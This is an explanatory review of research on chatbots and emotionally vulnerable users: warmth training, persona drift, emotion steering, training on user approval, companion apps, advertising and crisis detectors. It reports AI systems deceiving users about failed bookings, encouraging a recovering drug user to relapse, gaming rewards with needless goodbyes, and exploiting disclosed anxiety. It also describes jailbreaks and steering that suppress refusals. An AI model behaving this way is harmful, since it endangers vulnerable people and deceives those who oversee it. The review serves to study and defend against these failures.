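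This conflicts with the cold-style result. Both controls kept the users' messages and changed only the replies, but Shi and colleagues found a large loss without warmth, while Ibrahim and colleagues found almost none. Shi and colleagues probably trained their models more heavily. They used nearly ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate that Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models, although they went through the data once instead of twice. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models kept their mathematics scores, but in Shi and colleagues' study, training on the original replies cut DeepSeek's score on school mathematics problems from 82% to 55% and Llama's from 39% to 25%. General damage on this scale could easily hide a smaller effect of warmth.

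The studies also differ in model size. The cold-style check used only models with at least 32 billion parameters, while the only model that lost general knowledge in the earlier study was Llama-8b. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions for TruthfulQA and MedQA, which leave little room for softened answers like the one in the coughing example. The obvious next experiment is to fine-tune the larger models on the original replies, using the earlier study's lighter training and free-text answers.

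The best evidence against the title of Shi and colleagues' paper is their prompting experiment. They gave the earlier study's instruction to be warm to models they had not trained, so training data could not have caused a shift. With this instruction, Llama's accuracy was 43% on MedQA and 58% on TruthfulQA, compared with 55% and 74% when the prompt asked for direct answers. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2 points and 1 point. When the instruction put accuracy first and warmth second, Llama scored 59% and 80%, but its replies to mental-health questions scored much lower for empathy (3.8 out of 5, against 4.7).

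They also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. In one version every reply was warm. In the other, which they call adaptive, the tone depended on the subject, so mathematics got a direct reply and emotional support a warm one. After training on the uniformly warm version, accuracy on the three question sets above changed by at most 3 points. This is good evidence that matching the training data more closely to the test questions prevents much of the loss, although the training set included practice questions for MedQA.

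However, uniformly warm training made the models less honest when users pushed them towards a falsehood. MASK, the test from which the Disinfo questions come, measures this with prompts that pressure models to contradict what they otherwise state as true, such as a request for an article that proves the moon landing was a hoax. Uniformly warm training lowered honesty by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen3 and 13 for DeepSeek. Training with the adaptive tone lowered it by 8 points for Llama and 6 for DeepSeek, but raised it by 20 for Qwen3.

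The two studies are mostly compatible. Heavy fine-tuning can damage small models whatever the tone, and indiscriminate warmth can do further harm in some models and tasks. The studies differ on how much of the original 7.4 points was due to warmth. A distribution shift doesn't readily explain why sadness widened the gap but sentences about stakes didn't.

### Emotional sentences in EmoFact

Shi and colleagues tested emotional messages separately with a benchmark, EmoFact. They took 1,664 questions from ten datasets and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each one, which gave 13,312 emotional versions. They ran these on three versions each of Llama and DeepSeek: the base model, one trained on the smaller set with warm replies, and one trained on the same set with adaptive replies.

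The clearest loss was on Medical-o1, a set of medical reasoning questions.

| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Sentence before the question | Sentence after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | −1 | −26 |
| Llama, warm | −2 | −5 |
| Llama, adaptive | −2 | −5 |
| DeepSeek, base | −4 | −8 |
| DeepSeek, warm | −5 | −4 |
| DeepSeek, adaptive | +3 | +3 |

There were only 100 medical questions, so the small differences may be noise, but the 26-point drop is too large for that. Base Llama sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. This is understandable for some of the sentences, such as one in which the user feels "lost in a dark void" and sees no way out. A referral may be right for that user, but they also asked a medical question and should get the answer. The model could still answer almost as well when the same sentence came before the question, so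 it is misleading to call the result a loss of medical reasoning.

Emotional sentences raised MASK honesty scores in all six configurations, by 5 to 24 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotion makes the models respond more carefully. A model may instead respond to the user's despair without writing the false article it was asked for, and so never contradict itself. This explanation fits two other results: gains were larger when the emotional sentence came last, and desperate sentences raised Llama's honesty most. Deciding between the two explanations would require reading the replies.

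EmoFact doesn't clearly reproduce the finding about sadness. A sad sentence changed base DeepSeek's accuracy by +3 points on TruthfulQA, −5 on TriviaQA and −2 on MedQA. It changed the warm version's accuracy by −3, −2 and −2, so the average loss was only 1 point larger. But making this model warm had reduced its accuracy very little even without the sad sentence, so the comparison can't show whether sadness makes the loss from warmth worse.

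Some of the sentences also change more than the message's emotion. "Deadline in 30 minutes. I need this now" gives the model a good reason to be brief, just as "due at nine" did in the invented message. A stricter version of EmoFact would include such facts in both the calm and the emotional message.

### Drift away from the assistant

All of these tests use single messages, but people often talk about painful subjects over many turns. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a model during longer conversations. A chatbot developer trains a language model to play one character, a helpful assistant, but the model can also play many others.

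To find a direction for the assistant character, the researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including consultant, ghost and hermit. They averaged the activations for each role and compared them with the activations when the model answered as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

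where $\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the roles that the model fully adopted. A high score along this direction means that the model is close to its usual assistant character.

Next, other language models played users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The scores stayed high during coding and writing help. For all three models, they fell much lower in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Messages in which a user disclosed something painful were among those that led to the lowest scores. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's score, so drift depends more on what the user has just written than on the model's previous score.

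Therapy and coding conversations differ in subject and style as well as in how the user feels, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of emotion. The evidence linking drift to harm is also indirect. The researchers asked the model to play a role, then made a harmful request, and found a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between a low score and a harmful answer. The users in that test weren't distressed, and playing an angel moved the model about as far as playing a demon, but its answers as an angel were much less harmful.

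The proposed remedy is activation capping, which prevents the score from falling below a chosen limit $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the score, with $v$ scaled to length 1. If the limit is 5 and the score is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds $3v$ and the score becomes 5. If the score is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Unlike ordinary steering, capping has no effect on a model while it is behaving normally.

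Lu and colleagues tested capping on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks told the model to play a harmful character, and 65% to 88% of them worked without capping. Capping several layers in the later half of the network cut harmful responses by nearly 60%. It did not reduce overall performance on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. The researchers chose the layers and limit after trying many combinations on these same measures, so the results may be slightly too favorable. Other combinations lowered test scores more for the same reduction in harmful responses.

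The 60% figure doesn't apply to distressed users, for whom the evidence is two replayed conversations. In one, Llama's reply endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. In the other, Qwen's reply promised constant companionship to a user who was cutting off everyone else. With capping, both models' replies gently encouraged contact with other people, and Llama's acknowledged that the user was in serious distress. These results are encouraging, but two conversations can't show how often capping helps. A developer would also have to check its effect on harmless fiction, because requests for a distinctive creative voice cause drift too.

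### Steering valence and arousal

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, steered emotion more directly. They extracted a vector for each emotion from labelled Reddit posts, then combined the vectors' main components into two directions, one that best matched the model's own valence ratings of emotion words and one that best matched its arousal ratings. They steered Llama 3.1 8B along each direction and measured how often it refused harmful requests and how often it agreed with users' stated political opinions.

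| Steering along arousal | Refuses harmful requests | Agrees with the user's politics |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 93.5% | 61% |
| None | 86.5% | 78% |
| +0.30 | 59.5% | 84% |

Higher arousal made the model more compliant in both senses. Steering along random directions had almost no effect, so the increase wasn't just a result of disturbing the model's activations. Valence also affected compliance, but less predictably. On a survey of researchers' opinions, either raising or lowering valence reduced the model's agreement with the user.

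Stronger steering has larger effects. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell to 5% at +0.45, but at that strength 29% to 71% of the outputs under arousal steering no longer looked like the model's normal text, compared with less than 2% at strengths up to 0.20. Mathematics scores stayed within 1 point up to a strength of 0.10, and instruction-following scores stayed within 2 points up to 0.20. The table's figures come from strengths outside both of those ranges. Qwen3-14B responded much less to steering. Its refusal rate ranged from 67% to 95.5%, even with steering about seven times as strong.

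Sun and colleagues propose that steering arousal affects refusals largely by changing how likely the model is to use particular words. More than three quarters of Llama's refusals contained "I can't" at the start, and none of its compliant answers did. Words typical of refusals and words typical of compliance lie in different parts of the valence-arousal plane, so steering makes one group more likely and the other less likely. When the researchers froze the scores of 21 such words at their initial values, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26%, while freezing the scores of 21 random words had no effect.

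If that explanation is right, a tester who steers emotion and sees refusals change could wrongly conclude that the model's assessment of the user had changed, when the model might only have become less likely to write "can't". Sun and colleagues don't claim that this is the only mechanism. They also found that adding negative emotional phrases to a prompt lowered both internal scores and, in the strongest case, increased refusals by 30%. This links the steering result to changes in a prompt's wording, but it doesn't show that the two scores caused the extra refusals.

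### Warm replies and whose emotion they reflect

Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar effect on agreement in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering with the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made the model more sycophantic, while steering against them made it less sycophantic but needlessly harsh. Steering with the "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" vectors also increased harshness.

In one example, a user believes that their paintings predict disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explains coincidence and selective memory, and suggests testing the idea by sealing a dated painting with a witness. With the "loving" vector added, it treats the ability as a gift and recommends painting happier scenes. With "calm" subtracted, it swears at the user and demands that they see a psychiatrist immediately. Neither steered reply would help this person, and a developer who simply turned warmth down would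 replace validation of false beliefs with hostility.

The "calm" result appears to contradict Sun and colleagues, who found that lower arousal made models less likely to agree. But calm is pleasant as well as low in arousal, and the pleasantness may produce the agreement. The tests also differed, since Claude could soften its disagreement in free text while Llama had to choose an answer from a list.

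The vectors in the Claude result represent whichever emotion is relevant at a given token, not any one person's state. That emotion may be the user's while Claude reads the message, but it is more likely to be the tone of the assistant's next words while Claude writes the reply. Adding "loving" throughout the conversation can therefore change the reply without changing how the model represents the user, so the result isn't evidence about what the model does when it infers that a user feels loving. Chen and colleagues' demographic steering at least used directions trained to detect attributes of the user.

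Isolating the user's emotion would require a more specific direction. A tester could train it on conversations in which the user's emotion and the assistant's tone vary independently, so that sad users get cheerful replies as often as gentle ones. They would then steer only on the tokens of the user's message and ask the model how the user, the model itself, and a colleague mentioned in the message feel. If the direction is specific to the user's emotion, only the answer about the user should change.

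The last step is to remove the direction from the model's activations while it answers the sad version of the coughing question. Suppose the model had given the sad user a vague answer and the calm user a clear "no". If removing the direction brings back the clear "no", and removing a random direction of the same size doesn't, the model was probably using its representation of the user's sadness. The test should include models trained for warmth and models trained on users' approval, since training on approval can teach a model to single out vulnerable users.

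## When training rewards targeting vulnerable users

Developers can train a chatbot on its users' approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, or on engagement, such as time spent in the app. Most users may approve of honest advice, while a few prefer encouragement to do something that harms them. A chatbot trained on approval can then earn the most reward by identifying those few users and encouraging only them. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more errors with sad users even though their training didn't reward singling anyone out.

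### What a cue is worth

Take a chatbot for people who are tempted to gamble with their savings. It can either warn a user or encourage them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, call users "gameable" if harmful replies can win their approval. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and the chances of a thumbs-up (invented for this example) are these:

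| Reply | Other users (98%) | Gameable users (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Encouragement | 0.20 | 0.90 |

A chatbot that warns everyone gets a thumbs-up $0.98 \times 0.60 + 0.02 \times 0.40 = 59.6\%$ of the time, compared with 21.4% for one that encourages everyone. A chatbot that recognises the gameable users and encourages only them gets 60.6%. This is only one percentage point better than warning everyone, but training favours whatever scores higher, and the gain looks to the developer like a slight rise in satisfaction.

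Real cues are imperfect. Let $p$ be the probability that a user is gameable, given what they have written. Encouragement has the higher expected reward when

$$0.9p + 0.2(1-p) > 0.4p + 0.6(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac{4}{9}$$

Suppose 80% of gameable users sound desperate, and so do 5% of the others. A desperate-sounding user is then gameable with probability $0.016/(0.016+0.049) \approx 25\%$, so a warning still earns more reward than encouragement. If only 1% of the others sound desperate, the probability rises to 62% and encouragement earns more. A rough impression of someone's mood may therefore be too unreliable for targeting to increase reward. But if a model gets better at reading its users, targeting can start to earn more reward even though the reward function hasn't changed.

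### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this in a controlled experiment. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users in four settings: therapy-like chats, travel and event bookings, advice on risky choices, and political questions. In most settings, another copy of Llama played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the top-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They then trained the model to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

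When every user was gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, for example, the model learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

Not every user of a therapy chatbot would realistically reward harmful advice, so the researchers reduced the share of gameable users in that setting. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating other users appropriately. The way conversations were selected for training may have contributed to this. If gameable users gave the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of the best-rated sixteenth of conversations, so their preferences would have far more weight in training than their share of users. Thumbs-up data from real users could have the same bias if satisfied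 gameable users rate more often than others.

In one example, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked a model trained with 10% gameable users whether a small dose would help him through the week. The model told him to take the drug when its notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but urged him not to when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

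### Which cues marked a gameable user

In the main experiment, the model received notes about each user, written as if from earlier conversations. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that other users made their own decisions. This made gameable users easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues also tried weaker cues, with gameable users making up half the population.

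| Difference between gameable and other users | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Clear differences in the message, no notes | Harmful behaviour, faster than with notes about gullibility |
| Subtle differences in the message, no notes | Struggled to tell users apart after one message, but managed with two turns |
| Same opening message, different later replies | Harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with others |
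| Favourite colour in the notes, red or blue | Harmful behaviour, faster than with notes about gullibility |

None of these cues was an emotion, and both groups included people in obvious distress. One user who was not gameable was a nurse consumed by guilt and fear over her lottery habit. In the clear messages, the gameable users stood out because they seemed to be looking for permission. One, after a breakup, wondered whether a few cigarettes would be so terrible.

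The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model exploits inferred emotion. The researchers didn't examine the activations, so they can't say whether the model represented distress at all. But the model did use favourite colour, which has nothing to do with being easy to manipulate, because it predicted the ratings. Inferred distress would presumably work just as well wherever distressed users give higher ratings to harmful replies. Simulated ratings can't show whether real users do so.

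### Safety data and model judges

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety benchmarks, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was solved.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini filter out conversations with harmful replies before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking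 instead. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions included the fact that the user couldn't see the error.

Training on ratings from paid annotators offers some protection against this targeting, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it can't adapt them to one annotator's weaknesses. It could do so when users rate the replies, because they reveal a great deal about themselves in the conversation.

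### Feedback from real users

Meta has trained chatbots on real users' approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a model that predicts whether a reply will receive a "Love" reaction, and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested the chatbots on Meta AI's users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

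| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where emotions matter most. With the higher weight, the chatbot also gamed the reward by ending conversations unnecessarily with phrases like "bye, sending love!", because people often react to a friendly goodbye with a heart. Han and colleagues showed that a chatbot can game real users' approval, but they did not compare vulnerable users with others, so the study is not evidence of targeting.

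Data from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gives some evidence that real users reward replies that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as several simultaneous crises or suicidal thoughts. The researchers also looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example because Claude confirmed the user's story of being persecuted or scripted every message to their partner.

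In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice and showed signs of regret, but above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, probably because they didn't realise the beliefs were false. Approval is therefore least reliable as a reward when the harm is hard for users to notice.

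These ratings come from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use to score replies during training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts that invited such distortion. Choosing the replies the preference model scored highest did not change the rate of harmful ones much. So this preference model didn't reproduce the full incentive in the raw ratings, but it gave little protection against harmful replies either.

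### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a farewell. The researchers did this 200 times per app and counted replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user from leaving.

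The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The widely quoted average of 37% leaves out Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. Those who received a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. Those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Guilt-tripping and a role-played grab of the arm also kept people longer than the polite farewell, but had a smaller effect. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. In three quarters of a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, the participant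 said again that they wanted to leave.

This is good evidence that emotional appeals can raise engagement without pleasing the user, but it doesn't show that the apps exploit what they infer about a particular person. The appeals came after only four exchanges, in new accounts or fresh chats, so De Freitas and colleagues treat them as default behaviour. An app that appeals to everyone to stay only needs to recognise that the user is saying goodbye. To show targeting, researchers would have to send the same farewell from lonely and contented users and find that the lonely ones received more or stronger appeals.

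The audit also can't show what caused the behaviour. Training on engagement could produce it, but so could the developer's instructions or a character written to be clingy. The choice of reward clearly matters, though. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often because it was rewarded for hearts, and users gave hearts to goodbyes. Training a chatbot to maximise minutes in the app would instead reward it for preventing goodbyes.

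### Advertising and inferred emotion

A company can also profit from a user's emotions by using them to choose which ads to show. There is no public evidence so far that a major chatbot company selects ads based on emotions inferred from conversations, but companies have begun using conversations to choose ads.

In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's interactions with its AI to personalise the content and ads they see. The statement quoted by 9to5Mac lists exceptions for conversations about health, religion, sexual orientation, political views, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership, but not emotion. A conversation about depression would presumably count as health, but one about loneliness after a move might not. Thirty-six organisations objected in EPIC's *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot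 Advertising*, which asked the US consumer protection regulator to intervene.

OpenAI announced a US test of ads in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). The test covered users of the free version and the $8-a-month plan. OpenAI says ads can't appear near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics, and that advertisers get only aggregate figures and no access to chats. Its ad policies describe sensitive conversations in more detail than Meta's list does, and include unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, significant mental health distress, and vulnerability such as grief or loneliness.

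A company can't keep ads away from grieving or lonely users unless its system can recognise them. The same inference could help advertisers reach those users, so the company's rules for using such inferences matter more than whether it makes them.

### Tests that split users by type

Average scores can hide targeting. If 2% of users are gameable and a model gives harmful replies to 80% of them, that is only 1.6% of all users. A benchmark that gives the model no information about the user may not trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users, and its scores didn't differ from the original model's.

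Judges also need to know who the user is. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another model rate its safety from 1 to 7. The advice scored about 5 when the judge knew nothing about the user, but about 3 when the judge read a profile of a highly vulnerable user. This gap shows that a test can include vulnerable users and still miss harm if the judge sees only the reply. It isn't evidence of targeting, because the advice was identical. No human experts checked the ratings, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

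In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best template for a split test. They studied hidden instructions from a business, not training, but the design would suit both. They first recorded which of two options a model recommended without a sales goal, such as a $420 refund over a $150 voucher. Then they told it to promote the other option, without the customer knowing. Each customer message had two versions that differed by one sentence, for example "I feel very anxious about this and cannot think straight" or "I feel calm about this and can take my time."

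Two judge models checked whether each reply used that sentence to pressure the customer. The targeting effect is

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, anxious}} - e_{\text{no goal, anxious}}) - (e_{\text{goal, calm}} - e_{\text{no goal, calm}})$$

where $e$ is the share of replies that do so. If the goal raises this share from 2% to 20% for anxious customers and from 1% to 12% for calm ones, the effect is 18 − 11 = 7 percentage points. Subtracting the calm customers' increase removes pressure that the model applies to everyone.

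| Targeting effect in nine open models (percentage points) | Plain sales goal | Goal with points for success | Goal to be kept hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 6.7 | 11.6 | 0.4 |
| Money worries | 10.4 | 15.8 | 10.2 |

Of the 15 models tested, 12 used customers' disclosed distress or money worries to push the business's goal. The newest Gemini model had effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for money worries. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever promoted the business's option. GPT-5.4-mini put less pressure on customers who were short of money, and advised one of them not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell. So a model that knows someone is vulnerable doesn't necessarily target them. But the customers stated their feelings outright, so the study doesn't show what models do with emotions they have to infer.

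A developer could test the effect of training on approval by keeping the matched messages but comparing the model before and after training, instead of with and without a goal. Some of the anxious messages should suggest anxiety through their wording without naming it. Human readers should check a sample of the harmful replies, because exploitative replies can use many of the same words as comforting ones, and automatic detectors are weakest when the user is vulnerable. On the open models, Jiang and colleagues' detectors missed 15% to 29% of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, compared with 8% to 16% for the matched controls.

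A split test can find only the cues that the tester thought to vary, and few testers would think to vary a user's favourite colour. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend also inspecting the model's replies to the kinds of conversation used in training. A developer could start with the replies that earned the most reward, look for harmful ones, and check what the users who received them have in common.

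## Detecting distress in live conversations

A chatbot that can identify vulnerable users can exploit them, but it can also direct them to help. The large developers now run systems that do the latter, and legislators have begun to regulate how they do it. These systems look for severe distress, above all suicidal crisis, and mostly ignore everyday frustration, such as being unable to open a file.

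### Where the detector sits and what it triggers

The simplest detector is the chat model itself. Developers train it to detect signs of crisis and change its reply, for example to include a question about the user's safety or the name of a helpline. The model already processes the conversation, so detection adds almost no computation. The weakness is that the same model both assesses the user and continues the conversation. After forty replies agreeing with the user, its next reply will tend to follow the same pattern.

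A classifier separate from the chat model can scan the conversation. It can trigger a helpline banner even when the chat model's reply is poor, and the developer can adjust it without retraining the chat model. But this second model has to process every message, which takes a lot of compute at scale. A probe needs much less because it reuses activations that the chat model has already computed.

The developer also has to choose how much text the detector covers. "Who gets my dog if I don't leave a will?" is usually an ordinary question, but it may signal suicide risk if the user said an hour earlier that they can't go on. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to connect such signals within a conversation. It also introduces "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier conversations.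 OpenAI uses these notes only when they bear on a serious safety concern and keeps them for a limited time, but it still has to store a record of some users' most distressing moments.

OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant. It gives no starting rates, so readers can't tell how often responses are still unsafe. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

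The mildest response to detected distress is a gentler or more careful reply, and the next mildest is a banner. OpenAI also reroutes sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. ChatGPT's strongest response so far is to notify someone the user has chosen. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how an adult user can nominate a friend or relative, who has to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a brief message with the general reason but no chat details.

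ChatGPT's crisis feature only helps people who set it up in advance. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone already in crisis may find the setup difficult.

### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is still the main public source on how common sensitive conversations are. OpenAI estimated the share of weekly users and the share of messages that show each kind of sign. It also compared an updated GPT-5 with the August version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind.

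| | Weekly users | Messages | Replies that met OpenAI's standard, August | Replies that met it, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added together. In the suicide row, the figure for users includes only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also includes implicit ones.

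These percentages are small, but ChatGPT has more than one billion users a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the 0.15% rate still holds, about 1.5 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is far from certain, because the estimate is more than a year old and OpenAI warned at the time that it might change materially.

An automated grader produced the scores in the last two columns by applying OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. Clinicians also found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o, depending on the category.

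Those clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of judgements. Two clinicians who each approved 97% of the same replies would agree on at least 94% of them. The lower agreement doesn't contradict the 97% score, because the clinicians rated a different set of replies, which included GPT-4o's worse ones. But the 97% score measures compliance with OpenAI's rules and shouldn't be read as the share of replies a clinician would approve.

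### Claude's classifier and banner

On Claude.ai, Anthropic uses a separate classifier alongside its trained chat model. The classifier flags possible suicidal thoughts, as well as fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. A flag brings up a banner with helplines from ThroughLine, a company whose network covers more than 170 countries.

The current version, described in Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, can also link to a safety plan from the nonprofit Koko. The plan is a short personal guide to warning signs, ways of coping and people to call. After the banner appears, it doesn't appear again for about two hours. Anthropic accepts some false alarms because, it says, it would rather offer support that isn't needed than miss someone who could use it.

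Anthropic's published scores measure Claude's replies without the classifier or system prompt used on Claude.ai. The newest models below date from late 2025.

| Appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversation of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation partway through | 36% | 73% | 91% |

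In the last test, the model continues a conversation that an older Claude model had sometimes handled badly, and it treats the earlier replies as its own. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 are 1.4 points apart on single messages but 55 points apart on this test. A developer who tested only single messages would have thought Opus 4.1 was nearly as good as Opus 4.5.

None of these figures measures how many people in crisis the classifier misses or how many others it flags. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests on related topics, but that is the rate at which the chat model wrongly refuses, and it can't be used to estimate how often the banner appears without reason.

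The banner seems to be the main protection that an app adds. The evaluation group Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models, and published the results in August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access to compare their consumer apps with the programming interfaces that most evaluators test. Apart from the banners, the apps were not generally safer than the programming interfaces.

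### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company runs a detector on one million users, of whom 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of these users, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it doesn't flag 99% of the other users. The sensitivity and specificity are hypothetical and don't come from a real product.

Of the 1,500 users with such signs, the detector flags 1,350 and misses 150. Of the other 998,500, it wrongly flags 1%, or 9,985. Its precision is

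$$\frac{1{,}350}{1{,}350 + 9{,}985} \approx 12\%$$

so about seven of every eight flags are wrong. This happens because users without these signs outnumber the others by 666 to 1, and a small share of a huge group is still a lot of people. With $\pi$ for the prevalence, $s$ for sensitivity and $c$ for specificity, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c)}$$

and it shows which improvements are worth having.

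| Change to the example | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 1,500 | 9,985 | 13% |
| Specificity of 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| Prevalence of 0.07%, as for psychosis and mania | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| Second check on every flagged user | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |

Catching every case barely changes the precision, while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% raises it almost fivefold. The last row assumes a second detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity whose errors are independent of the first's. In practice the errors will overlap, because both detectors may wrongly flag the same text, such as a murder mystery. The second detector also misses another 135 people whom the first had correctly flagged.

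The same arithmetic affects the prevalence estimates. The detector in the example flags 1.13% of users, so a company that counted every flag as a real case would overestimate the prevalence more than sevenfold. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can greatly change the numbers for such rare events, and that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. It doesn't publish the precision or sensitivity behind its estimates, so outsiders can't tell how far off the 0.15% might be.

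### Activation probes as a first filter

A sensitivity of 90% at a specificity of 99% may also be optimistic. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) measured a similar trade-off in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's output could lead to serious harm. They trained the probes on invented examples and tested them on six other datasets, including medical conversations and a mental-health dataset.

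At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best monitor based on a language model caught 55%. The probe needed about a millionth of the computation used by monitors of similar overall accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the monitors could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

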